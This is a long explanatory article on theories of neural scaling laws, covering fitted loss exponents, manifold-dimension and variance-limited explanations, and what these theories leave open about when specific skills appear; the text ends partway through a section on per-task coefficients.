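# Theories of neural scaling exponents: what they explain about loss and what they leave open about skills

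## Loss, scaling exponents and what a claim about skills would say

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data, and the computation used to train it. For language models, the formula is close to a power law over several orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve, and forecast the error of a much larger model before training it. Why the curve is a power law and why it falls as steeply as it does are open questions with several competing answers. It is also unclear what the curve implies about skills such as arithmetic or writing code, because it predicts only the average error over all text.

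### Loss and the power law

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that came next had probability p, the error at that position is −ln p. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of this error over text that the model did not see in training. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A loss of 2 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is e^(−2), or about 14%.

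No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. This randomness sets a floor, E, and the part of the loss above the floor is the reducible loss. A power law in model size then has the form

L(N) − E = A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, α is the scaling exponent and A is the coefficient. On a graph with logarithmic axes the reducible loss is a straight line. The exponent gives its slope and the coefficient its height.

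Suppose α is 0.076. Making a model ten times larger then leaves 10^(−0.076), or about 84%, of the reducible loss, whatever the starting size. A hundredfold increase leaves about 70%, and halving the reducible loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times larger. With an exponent of 0.34, a tenfold increase leaves 46%, and an eightfold increase is enough to halve the reducible loss. Doubling the coefficient A doubles the reducible loss at every size but does not change these ratios.

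### The fitted laws and their revisions

The exponent 0.076 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate law for each resource, for the case where that resource alone holds the model back:

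- model size N: L = (N_c/N)^0.076
- dataset size D, in tokens: L = (D_c/D)^0.095
- training compute C, spent in the best way: L = (C_c/C)^0.050

These formulas have no floor term, so in this fit the 84% applies to the whole loss. With the fitted N_c of about 8.8 × 10^13, a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.38 nats and one with ten billion has a loss of 1.99. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero, though they saw no sign of flattening in their data. They also pointed out that constants such as N_c depend on how text is tokenized and so have no fundamental meaning, and theorists have mostly tried to explain the exponents instead.

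Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a single formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The second is the extra loss a perfectly trained model has because its size is finite, and the third is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on finite data. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the group built to test its advice on dividing compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so most new compute should go into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues instead put the exponent near 0.5, which means that model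 size and data should grow at the same rate.

A later refit changed the Chinchilla exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, fitted the same formula again and obtained 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper made the mismatch worse by rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28.

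| Fit | Floor (nats per token) | Size exponent α_N | Data exponent α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The data exponent rose by almost a third, and its coefficient rose fivefold. But for a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the two formulas (with unrounded exponents) give losses within 1% of each other. A larger exponent, a larger coefficient and a higher floor can largely cancel out over the range where there is data.

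The much larger gap between 0.076 and 0.34 has more to do with what the two groups measured. One cause is that the fit behind 0.076 has no loss floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Under the refitted Chinchilla law with unlimited data, going from one to ten billion parameters lowers the total loss from 2.17 to 1.98 nats. Ignoring the floor would give an exponent of 0.04 over that range, although the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.35. Between 10 and 100 million parameters, it would give 0.14.

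Another cause is how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) removed those parameters from the Chinchilla law and restricted the models to the smaller sizes of the 2020 study. The best model size then grew as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to the 2020 study's 0.73. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) shifted every model's count by up to 40 million parameters in either direction, and the fitted size exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. The practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter was more stable and held under three different interpretations of how large the Chinchilla models were.

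*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) concerns systematic biases in a second Chinchilla method, which fits parabolas to the losses of models with equal compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most and least optimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of that spread came from poor optimization in the standard procedure. But on a synthetic data set, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. Fitted exponents are therefore too uncertain for a match to the second decimal place to be much evidence for a theory.

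### Fitting an exponent and deriving one

A researcher fits an exponent by assuming a power law and adjusting α until the curve matches the measured losses. The fitted value summarizes the models that were measured, but it doesn't explain why α should be 0.34 rather than 0.6 or predict what would happen with a different kind of data.

A derivation of the scaling exponent α starts from some property of the data or the architecture. The researcher makes assumptions about how a network learns, works out mathematically what α must be, and only then checks the result against the loss curve. If the property can be measured, this check can show that the theory is wrong.

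An appendix by Hoffmann and colleagues gives two theoretical arguments about the exponents, neither of which uses any fact about language. They expected the size term to be proportional to 1/N^(1/2), based on approximation theory for two-layer networks. A known limit on training by stochastic gradient steps rules out a data term that falls faster than 1/D^(1/2). Their fit gave exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. The size exponent is below the expected 0.5. The data exponent is consistent with the limit, but the limit does not explain why it is 0.28.

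Most later theories use facts about the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) describes as mainstream the view that power laws in the data produce the power law in the loss, so different data should give a different exponent. The paper argues instead that generic features of the architecture and training fix the exponents at one third, for both data and model size, and that the details of the data mainly change the coefficients. It cites the two Chinchilla values for the data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to one third. They are close, but a range that wide is also consistent with theories that predict other exponents.

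A better test is to change the data and measure how the scaling exponents change. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on progressively simplified versions of English. The exponent for model size shifted steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This result doesn't fully support either view.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is already taking shape. On scaling exponents, though, they conclude that "no framework can robustly predict the observed exponents" in advance from properties of the dataset and architecture across realistic settings. Their candidate explanations include the dimension of the data, the crowding of features inside a model, and power laws hidden in the structure of tasks. They add that architecture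 and optimizer may matter, and they mention work by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) as recent progress. They consider a quantitative prediction of the exponents from first principles the decisive test of any such theory. They also remark that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's one third, but the fits are too imprecise to settle the matter.

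### Three questions about skills

Here, a skill is an ability that a tester can check separately, such as adding three-digit numbers or closing brackets in code. The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, so the same exponent is compatible with many different sets of skills.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the Chinchilla model with Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters, trained with the same compute on about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts from different sources. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). The loss law had correctly predicted that the smaller model trained on more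 data would have lower loss, but it has no term that could have identified those four subjects. Such unevenness is not rare. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, observe that average loss can follow a smooth curve while some individual tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse as models grow.

Three questions bring out what a theory implies about skills, and they apply to every theory below.

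1. **Which skills does a model of a given scale have?** A full answer would start from the model's size and its training data and end in a list that a tester could check: this model can add three-digit numbers and cannot yet multiply them.
2. **In what order do the skills come?** This asks for less. A theory could rank addition before multiplication, and be right, without giving the model size at which either appears.
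3. **Does each skill come suddenly or gradually?** Accuracy on a task might climb from chance to near perfection while the model merely triples in size, or it might take a thousandfold increase. The word "emergence" refers to the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack, often over a narrow range of scale.

An answer about skills counts in a theory's favor only if it follows from the assumptions that produce the exponent. If a researcher has to add a separate assumption about skills, the answer comes from that assumption, which needs its own evidence. Having no answer is not a defect in a theory of loss, provided nobody uses the theory to forecast abilities. Simon and colleagues compare the theory they hope for to physics and the study of a model's capabilities to psychology. They place the two at opposite ends of the science of deep learning, with the study of a network's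 internal mechanisms in between.

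## Model size and the dimension of the data manifold

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but almost every such list looks like static. Photographs of cats differ in far fewer ways, such as pose, lighting and fur. Many researchers therefore picture the images as points on a curved surface, the data manifold, inside the 3,072-dimensional space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions along it. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the exponent for model size from d alone. The paper defines the manifold by the task as well as the data, because a trained network keeps only the features that help its predictions. For a language model, these are the features of the preceding text that bear on the next token.

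### Cutting the manifold into cells

Suppose that the manifold is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that the network has to approximate a smooth function f on it. Cut the cube into N small cells of side s. Since N = s^(−d), the side is s = N^(−1/d). The crudest model stores one constant for each cell, so N is also its number of parameters. The steepness of f has a limit, so within a cell f strays from the constant by an amount proportional to s. The squared error is then of order s²:

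piecewise constant fit: L ∝ s² = N^(−2/d)

A better model fits a sloping plane in each cell. The plane captures the linear part of f, and the error that remains comes from curvature and is proportional to s². Squaring it gives

piecewise linear fit: L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan apply the piecewise linear formula to networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. The function can have many more pieces than the network has parameters, but the network cannot adjust the pieces independently, so Sharma and Kaplan measure capacity by the number of parameters.

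With d = 8, halving the side of every cell takes 2^8 = 256 times as many parameters and reduces the loss by a factor of 2^4 = 16. Since 16 is the square root of 256, α = 4/8 = 0.5. With d = 53, the same halving would take about 9 × 10^15 times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan use this to explain why power laws hold over so many orders of magnitude. They argue that an enormous change in N changes the resolution only modestly, and that loss should vary smoothly over a modest change in resolution.

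Language models minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the exponent is the same. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. If q = p + δ, the divergence can be expanded in powers of δ. The linear term is the sum of δ over all possible tokens, which is zero because p and q each sum to one. The leading term is therefore half the sum of δ²/p. If the network's output scores are piecewise linear, δ is of order s² and the divergence is of order s⁴. The reducible loss, which is the loss minus the entropy of the text, therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

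This argument gives an upper bound on the error. The bound is a good estimate when f is generic, with no special structure for the network to exploit. If f is simpler, the loss can fall faster, so the theory predicts only that α is at least about 4/d. This prediction also assumes that f is smooth. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, point out that many natural signals are rough. In a turbulent fluid, for example, the difference in velocity between two points grows only as the cube root of their distance. For a target whose differences grow as distance to the power h, Succi et al. put the exponent at 4h/d, which is below 4/d whenever h is less than one.

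### Measuring the dimension from neighbors

Testing the formula requires a way to measure d without using the loss, because computing d as 4/α would be circular. Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from distances between activations in the trained network. They treated each input's activations in the last hidden layer as a point in space. For each of about 12,000 points, they found the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and r₂ to the second nearest.

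The ratio of these distances can be used to estimate the dimension because the volume of a ball of radius r grows as r^d. When d is large, nearly all of the volume is close to the surface, so the second neighbor is usually only slightly farther away than the first. If the points are about equally dense across this small region, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is μ^(−d). For example, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points on a two-dimensional surface, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. Plotting the logarithm of the fraction of points whose ratio exceeds μ against the logarithm of μ gives a straight line with slope −d.

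On artificial data of known dimension, the method was reliable up to about d = 20. Above that, it usually underestimated the dimension.

### Tests at low dimension

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula on functions whose dimension they could control. They let a randomly initialized teacher network depend on between 2 and 19 inputs, then trained student networks of many sizes to reproduce its outputs on unlimited fresh random inputs. For both squared error and cross-entropy, 4/α was close to the dimension measured in the students. The number of inputs was somewhat higher, at about 5.5/α, probably because random teachers are not fully generic functions of their inputs. When Sharma and Kaplan instead used the most nonlinear of 5,000 random teachers, the number of inputs was closer to 4/α, at 4.6/α.

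Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, also fitted 4/α = d well. This evidence is weaker, because even the smallest classifiers overfitted, and on three other image sets the power law was less clear. Other researchers, using stronger networks on CIFAR-10, had reported an exponent near 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension near 8, the same values as in the example above.

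Particle physics allows a stricter test because d is known in advance. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a collision's squared amplitude, which determines how likely the outcome is, from the particles' momenta. A collision that produces n particles has d = 3n − 4. For one that produces a top quark, its antiparticle and a Higgs boson, d is 5 and the bound is 0.8. The fitted size exponent was 1.00 with 10,000 training examples and 1.85 with 100,000. With 100 examples it was 0.60, because the shortage of data soon stopped larger networks from improving the predictions. The neighbor method recovered the correct d in well-trained networks.

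The bound held wherever data were plentiful, but the exponent could be more than twice the bound. A parallel argument applies to dataset size. Across other collisions, the exponents for dataset size fell as the number of particles rose, except in collisions that produce only two particles. The amplitudes of those collisions change sharply at some angles, where a flat piece fits badly.

### Language models

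Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent α of 0.076 for language models, which gives 4/α ≈ 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension d of at least 90 in the activations of the smallest GPT-2, recorded at the last token of 10,000 different passages. These values satisfy the inequality α ≥ 4/d, but 4/90 is only 0.044, well below 0.076. The true gap may be wider, because the method tends to underestimate high dimensions.

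They suggested several possible causes. The function may have special structure that lets the loss fall faster. A transformer may also superimpose several manifolds in the same activations, which would raise the measured dimension above the relevant one. They measured a dimension of about 7 when they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, so one number may not describe the manifold at every scale.

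Later measurements differ widely. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) sampled 32 tokens from each of many documents and used a related estimator to find dimensions between about 13 and 20. Their estimate for the Pile rose from 15.6 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.0 with a model of about 12 billion parameters. The estimator may explain part of the disagreement with Sharma and Kaplan, whose 2020 study also got lower values from it for GPT-2's later layers.

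Havrilla and Liao also proved a different formula, α = 2/d for transformers, assuming that the target function has limited steepness but not that it has limited curvature. With d = 15.6 for GPT-2, the formula gives 0.13, while the fitted exponent is 0.076. Their parallel formula for dataset size was more accurate, coming within 0.02 of the measured exponents on three text datasets.

The choice of formula matters as much as the choice of fitted exponent:

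| Fitted size exponent | Implied dimension, 4/α | Implied dimension, 2/α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 53 | 26 |
| 0.34 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 12 | 6 |

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α and treats the low value from the Chinchilla fit as more meaningful, arguing that the 2020 study trained its large models on too little data. Succi and colleagues prefer the small exponents because they describe how slowly the total loss falls, including its floor. But the cell-cutting argument is about the reducible loss, so 0.34 is the better number to compare with 4/d. This gives a dimension of about 12, just below Havrilla and Liao's range and far below 90.

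This apparent support for the theory depends on measurements that may not be of dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the dimension of a representation cannot rise from one layer to the next in networks whose layers limit how far they can stretch distances, which covers most architectures. Yet in three language models (from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families), neighbor-based estimates of dimension rose through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer also note that a finite vocabulary yields only separate points, so the exact dimension of a language model's representations is zero. Their estimates closely followed how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, which is a property of the spectrum from which the exponent is derived in random-feature models.

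Cell-cutting only requires the data to look d-dimensional at the scales a model can resolve, so the dimension of zero is a less serious problem than the rising estimates of d. For text, no current estimate of d is reliable enough to test the formula.

### Tasks made of separate parts

The inequality α ≥ 4/d allows exponents much larger than 4/d, and Sharma and Kaplan predicted the exact exponent in one such case. In that case, the manifold is a product of smaller ones, so each input consists of several unrelated parts, and the target is a sum of functions of the separate parts. The network can learn each function in its own block of units and add the results. The measured dimension is the sum of the parts' dimensions, but the exponent depends only on the largest of them.

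They tested this with two teachers. One had three inputs, a measured dimension of 2.98 and 4/α = 3.3. The other had six inputs, a measured dimension of 5.31 and 4/α = 4.9. When they added the outputs of the two teachers, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two individual dimensions, but 4/α stayed near the value for the six-input teacher alone. Adding the outputs of two or three different three-input teachers also left 4/α near 3.

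Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022), in *Precision Machine Learning*, found a more general version. A product of three numbers can be computed in two steps, each multiplying only two numbers. On formulas that can be split into steps like this, networks at first improved as if d were the largest number of variables in any one step. Language may well have such structure, which would be one reason for an exponent above 4/d.

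For skills, the product result means that the exponent doesn't show what the network learns quickly. If two parts have dimensions 3 and 6, equal coefficients and a fixed share of the parameters each, a thousandfold increase in model size cuts the loss 10,000-fold on the three-dimensional part and 100-fold on the six-dimensional part. The three-dimensional part then contributes about 1% of the remaining loss. The final slope would be the same whether the network had mastered a dozen such parts or none.

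Skills are even harder to infer from a single manifold. A cell is a region of inputs in which the network applies one linear rule, and the derivation does not connect cells with abilities a tester could name. We therefore cannot use the theory to list the skills of a model with a given N. We cannot use it to rank them either, because a larger N refines the whole manifold at once. The theory does imply that improvement is gradual everywhere, but this follows from assuming a smooth target and is not a finding about skills.

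An experiment with image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), merging the classes into broader ones changed the task but not the exponent for dataset size. The paper interprets this to mean that the networks mostly learn the shape of the input data rather than structure specific to the task.

The manifold theory may not apply to some skills at all. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. The exact solution has the structure of a mathematical group and no intrinsic dimension, but the usual estimators still give a plausible value for one. A power law fitted to the loss appears stable for a single modulus, but its exponent changes by 50% between moduli.

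### A dimension for each task

The product result does suggest how to bring skills in. If text consisted of separate tasks, each on its own manifold, the reducible loss would be a sum,

L(N) − E = A₁/N^(4/d₁) + A₂/N^(4/d₂) + …

with a dimension and a coefficient for each task. Both numbers are necessary even to predict the order of learning. Suppose one task has dimension 4 and another has dimension 8, so that their exponents are 1 and 0.5. If the four-dimensional task has a coefficient 100 times larger, its loss remains the higher of the two until N reaches 10,000, although it falls faster throughout. The cell-cutting argument says nothing useful about coefficients, which depend on how steep and how curved each function is and on how often the task occurs in the text.

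Someone would also have to identify the tasks before looking at the loss curves. Otherwise almost any curve could be split into a suitable sum of power laws. Some evidence from images suggests that different classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, but Schulte and Rügamer found the same impossible rise through the layers when they estimated the dimension class by class. For language models the differences may be too small to help. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) puts the dimension of the internal states that models pass through while reasoning at about 20 to 25, regardless of subject or model size. Measured dimension has some connection with ability. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that five language models have a high-dimensional stage where the representations first become useful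 for other tasks. But that result concerns the layers inside a trained model and does not show which skills come with size.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) is the closest existing attempt at such an extension. Brill models the data as many separate clusters of very unequal size, each with its own function to learn. The general formula allows each cluster its own dimension and coefficient, and the model assigns each unit of capacity to the cluster where it lowers the loss most, so the largest clusters come first. To solve the equations, however, Brill gives all clusters the same dimension and coefficient, which removes the differences that would distinguish one skill from another. The order of learning then depends on the assumed distribution of cluster sizes, not on geometry. The clusters also do not correspond to known skills, and Brill leaves the search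 for them in real data to future work.

Even a full list of dimensions and coefficients would not explain sudden change. A sum of power laws cannot produce a skill that stays at chance while models grow a thousandfold and then appears, because the loss on every task already falls in the smallest models. A task with dimension 2 has an exponent of 2, so a tenfold larger model cuts the loss on it a hundredfold, which could look abrupt on a test even though the loss was falling all along. Brill's model does include a waiting period, since a small cluster gets no capacity until the model has fitted the larger ones well enough. The loss on that cluster then falls as a power law in the capacity assigned to it. The wait comes from the rule for sharing capacity, which Brill's model adds to the manifold argument.

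## Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

The cell-cutting argument describes how loss falls with model size when data are unlimited. In practice both model size and data are finite, and usually one of them holds the model back more than the other. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, by Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, covers growth in either resource when that resource is the bottleneck and when it is not. This gives four cases:

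| What grows | Bottleneck | Name | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data | Resolution-limited | Loss falls as D^(−n/d), with n at least 4 |
| Model size | Model size | Resolution-limited | Loss falls as N^(−n/d), with n at least 4 |
| Data | Model size | Variance-limited | Loss approaches a limit as 1/D |
| Model width | Data | Variance-limited | Loss approaches a limit as 1/width |

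The resolution-limited exponents depend on the data through the dimension d. The variance-limited exponent is 1 for any dataset.

### Why the exponent is 1

A very simple model shows where the 1 comes from. Suppose that a model predicts everyone's height with a single number. With unlimited data it would learn the true mean, and its average squared error would be the variance of heights, σ². With a sample of D people it learns the sample mean, which misses the true mean by a random amount. The average square of that miss is σ²/D, so the expected error on new people is

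σ² + σ²/D

The extra error falls as 1/D whether the numbers are heights, incomes or daily rainfall. Only the coefficient σ² changes.

A small neural network with plenty of data behaves the same way. For any setting of its weights, the training loss is an average over D examples, so it differs from the loss on the whole population by a random amount with variance proportional to 1/D. The trained weights therefore differ from those that unlimited data would give by an error δ of order 1/√D. If we expand the test loss in powers of δ, the linear term averages out because errors in opposite directions cancel, and the quadratic term is of order δ², or 1/D. The argument requires only that a limit exists at infinite data and that the loss varies smoothly near that limit. Bahri and colleagues present the argument for training that uses all the data at every step. They expect it to hold for small batches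 too, but did not prove this.

The argument for width (the number of units in each layer) concerns a different source of randomness, the initial weights. Two networks of the same width that start from different random weights give slightly different predictions after the same training. As width grows, the predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, and their variance around that limit is proportional to 1/width. The loss is a smooth function of the predictions, so it approaches its limit at the same rate.

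The number of parameters N in a deep network grows as the square of its width, so an exponent of 1 in width is an exponent of 0.5 in N. The exponent in N is 1 only for linear models, in which each parameter multiplies one fixed feature.

The exponent also doesn't determine the sign of the correction. In *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, Andreassen and Dyer (2020) found that the gap between finite-width and infinite-width networks closes at a definite rate, but that either can perform better, depending on details of the optimization.

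### Distance to the nearest training example

Now suppose the network is large enough to fit every training example exactly, so the amount of data limits performance. If D examples are spread over a d-dimensional surface, each accounts for about 1/D of the volume, so the distance from a new input to the nearest example is of order D^(−1/d).

At a training example, the network's output equals the target, so the loss is zero. If the network and the target function have limited steepness, the loss at a distance r from the example is at most proportional to r. This gives an upper bound on the loss of order D^(−1/d).

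Smoothness gives a better estimate because it allows the loss near a training example to be expanded in powers of r. The constant term is zero, and so is the linear term, because the loss is at its minimum there. If the first nonzero term is of order r^n, the loss falls as D^(−n/d), with n at least 2. If the network fits the target with linear pieces, as in the cell-cutting argument, the squared error grows as r⁴, so n is at least 4 and the exponent is at least 0.4 for d = 10.

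The same argument works for model size if a network with N parameters can match the target at about N points, and it gives the exponent 4/d that Sharma and Kaplan obtained by dividing the manifold into cells. The theory therefore predicts equal exponents for data and model size. Barkeshli and colleagues found evidence against this prediction in experiments where simplifying the text changed the model-size exponent but left the data exponent near 0.5. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) derives unequal exponents from a model of data in which each feature appears in only a few inputs.

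### Two exponents at the same time

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) explains that at any moment one resource is the bottleneck and has the data-dependent exponent, while the other has the variance-limited exponent. The four cases are therefore not phases that a model passes through. For example, if a very wide network is trained on 10,000 images, adding images would lower its loss as D^(−n/d), while adding width would bring its loss closer to a limit, with the gap shrinking as 1/width.

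Atanasov and colleagues also found exceptions to the universal exponent of 1 in random-feature models, which are linear regressions on fixed random functions of the input. If the random weights have uneven structure, the exponent for width can differ from 1. Random variation between networks can also slow the gains from data long before there are as many examples (D) as parameters (N). Comparing N with D is therefore an unreliable way to find the bottleneck.

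### Where the exponent of 1 holds

Bahri and colleagues tested the 1/D prediction with networks of about 1,000 parameters on standard image sets, averaging over 20 random subsets at each size. For the 1/width prediction, they trained networks between 64 and 11,585 units wide on only 100 images and subtracted the theoretical loss at infinite width. The exponents were close to 1 across several datasets and architectures, with both squared error and cross-entropy. But the training was unusual in using full batches and small learning rates, and the runs that varied width lasted at most 500 steps.

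The exponent changes under other conditions. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) used three of the same image datasets to test larger models with a small dataset and larger datasets with a small model. They found exponents near 0.5 in both cases and could not reproduce the value of 1. They suggest that different learning rates and initial weights may explain the difference.

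The scaling exponent for width also depends on training time. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analyzes a solvable model in which the gap to infinite width shrinks as 1/width early in training and as width^(−c) later, where c depends on the architecture and the task. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports such exponents, different for each task and far from 1, in the training losses of networks trained on ImageNet photographs and Wikipedia text. This change in exponent fits the bottleneck picture, since training time limits every network early on, when width is in surplus, but width can become the bottleneck after long training.

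The scaling exponent for language models can be close to 1 when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and retuned the regularization (a penalty on large weights) at each size. The gap between the loss and its limit of 3.43 nats shrank as N^(−1.02), where N is the number of parameters. The corresponding Chinchilla exponent is 0.34.

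This resembles variance-limited scaling, but widening a deep network should give about N^(−0.5). The fit is also sensitive to small changes, because it estimates three constants from only four model sizes. The estimated limit varied by up to 0.02 between random seeds, enough to move the exponent to roughly 0.8 or 1.4.

The result for ensembles is easier to explain. When the outputs of K separately trained models were averaged, the loss approached its limit at a rate close to 1/K, as expected, because averaging K independent predictions divides their variance by K. With models of 300 million parameters, the limit was 3.34, lower than for a single model of unlimited size. Adding models to an ensemble and enlarging a single model therefore had almost the same exponent but different limiting losses.

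### Same images, different labels

To find out what sets the resolution-limited exponent, Bahri and colleagues changed the task and the inputs separately. The class-merging experiment mentioned earlier changed the task, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The number of merged categories affected performance but not the exponent for data. To change the inputs, they added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and kept the ten classes. The strength of the noise strongly affected the exponent.

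The manifold picture can explain the effect of noise. Independent noise in each pixel moves images off their low-dimensional surface in thousands of directions, which should raise d and make the loss fall more slowly.

The regrouping result matters more for skills. A network trained on the original labels must learn to tell a maple from an oak, while one trained on broad categories only has to recognize a tree. This difference in ability is easy to test, but it did not change the exponent, which depended on the images rather than the task.

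This fits poorly with the manifold theory, because Sharma and Kaplan's manifold depends on the task as well as the data. A coarser task should need fewer features, which should lower the manifold's dimension and increase the exponent.

The evidence comes from one image dataset and one type of network, and the broad categories grouped similar things together. Random groupings might have changed the exponent. The experiment also has no direct counterpart in language modeling, where the target is the next token of the same text, so changing the targets also changes the inputs.

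### What the exponents of a chemistry model revealed

In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to MIST, a family of transformers that learn by filling in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings. They trained 138 models with 393,000 to 603 million parameters and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula with extra terms for badly chosen training settings. The exponent was 0.93 for model size and 0.54 for data.

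They interpreted the 0.93 exponent as variance-limited scaling and the 0.54 exponent as resolution-limited scaling with n at least 4. The dimension of the molecular data would then be at least 4/0.54, or about 7.4. They concluded that data were the main bottleneck, probably because the training molecules were too similar or too low in quality.

Both interpretations are weakly supported. The 95% interval for the size exponent runs from 0.77 to 1.09, which excludes the 0.5 that the theory gives for widening a deep network. The figure of 7.4 for the dimension depends on the form of the fit. A fit without the terms for training settings gave a data exponent of 0.75, and so a dimension of at least 5.3, though it predicted the losses less accurately. The figure of 7.4 also cannot test the theory's formula, because it was calculated from the exponent using that formula.

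Even if the figure is right, it describes the whole collection of molecules and not any particular chemical task. Wadell and colleagues also fine-tuned two MIST models, with 28 million and 1.8 billion parameters, to predict measured or calculated properties. These were their average errors on five benchmarks (lower is better, and the units differ between rows):

| Benchmark | 28 million parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
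|---|---|---|
| QM9 (twelve quantum properties) | 3.782 | 1.766 |
| Lipo (affinity for fats over water) | 0.699 | 0.507 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | 0.249 | 0.275 |
| QM8 (response to light) | 0.0089 | 0.0103 |

The larger model was clearly better on Lipo and on QM9, where the error on each of the twelve properties fell by a factor of about two to three. It was worse on QM8, and the differences on ESOL and FreeSolv were within the margin of error. The larger model was also trained on about eight times as many molecules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. But one could not predict gains on Lipo and none on ESOL from the two exponents or the dimension of 7.4.

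Wadell and colleagues used a separate model to explain why the data exponent was so much smaller than the size exponent. In this model, each training text is linked to a few "concepts", some much rarer than others, and the rare ones require disproportionately more data. This comes closer to describing skills, but it relies on an added assumption about how often concepts occur, and the concepts do not correspond to named chemical abilities.

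### Coefficients for separate tasks

An exponent that is 1 for every dataset cannot distinguish one ability from another. The coefficients might. Suppose that a tester divides the data into tasks and measures the loss on each one while a small model is trained on more and more examples. For task k, the variance argument gives

L_k(D) = L_k(∞) + c_k/D

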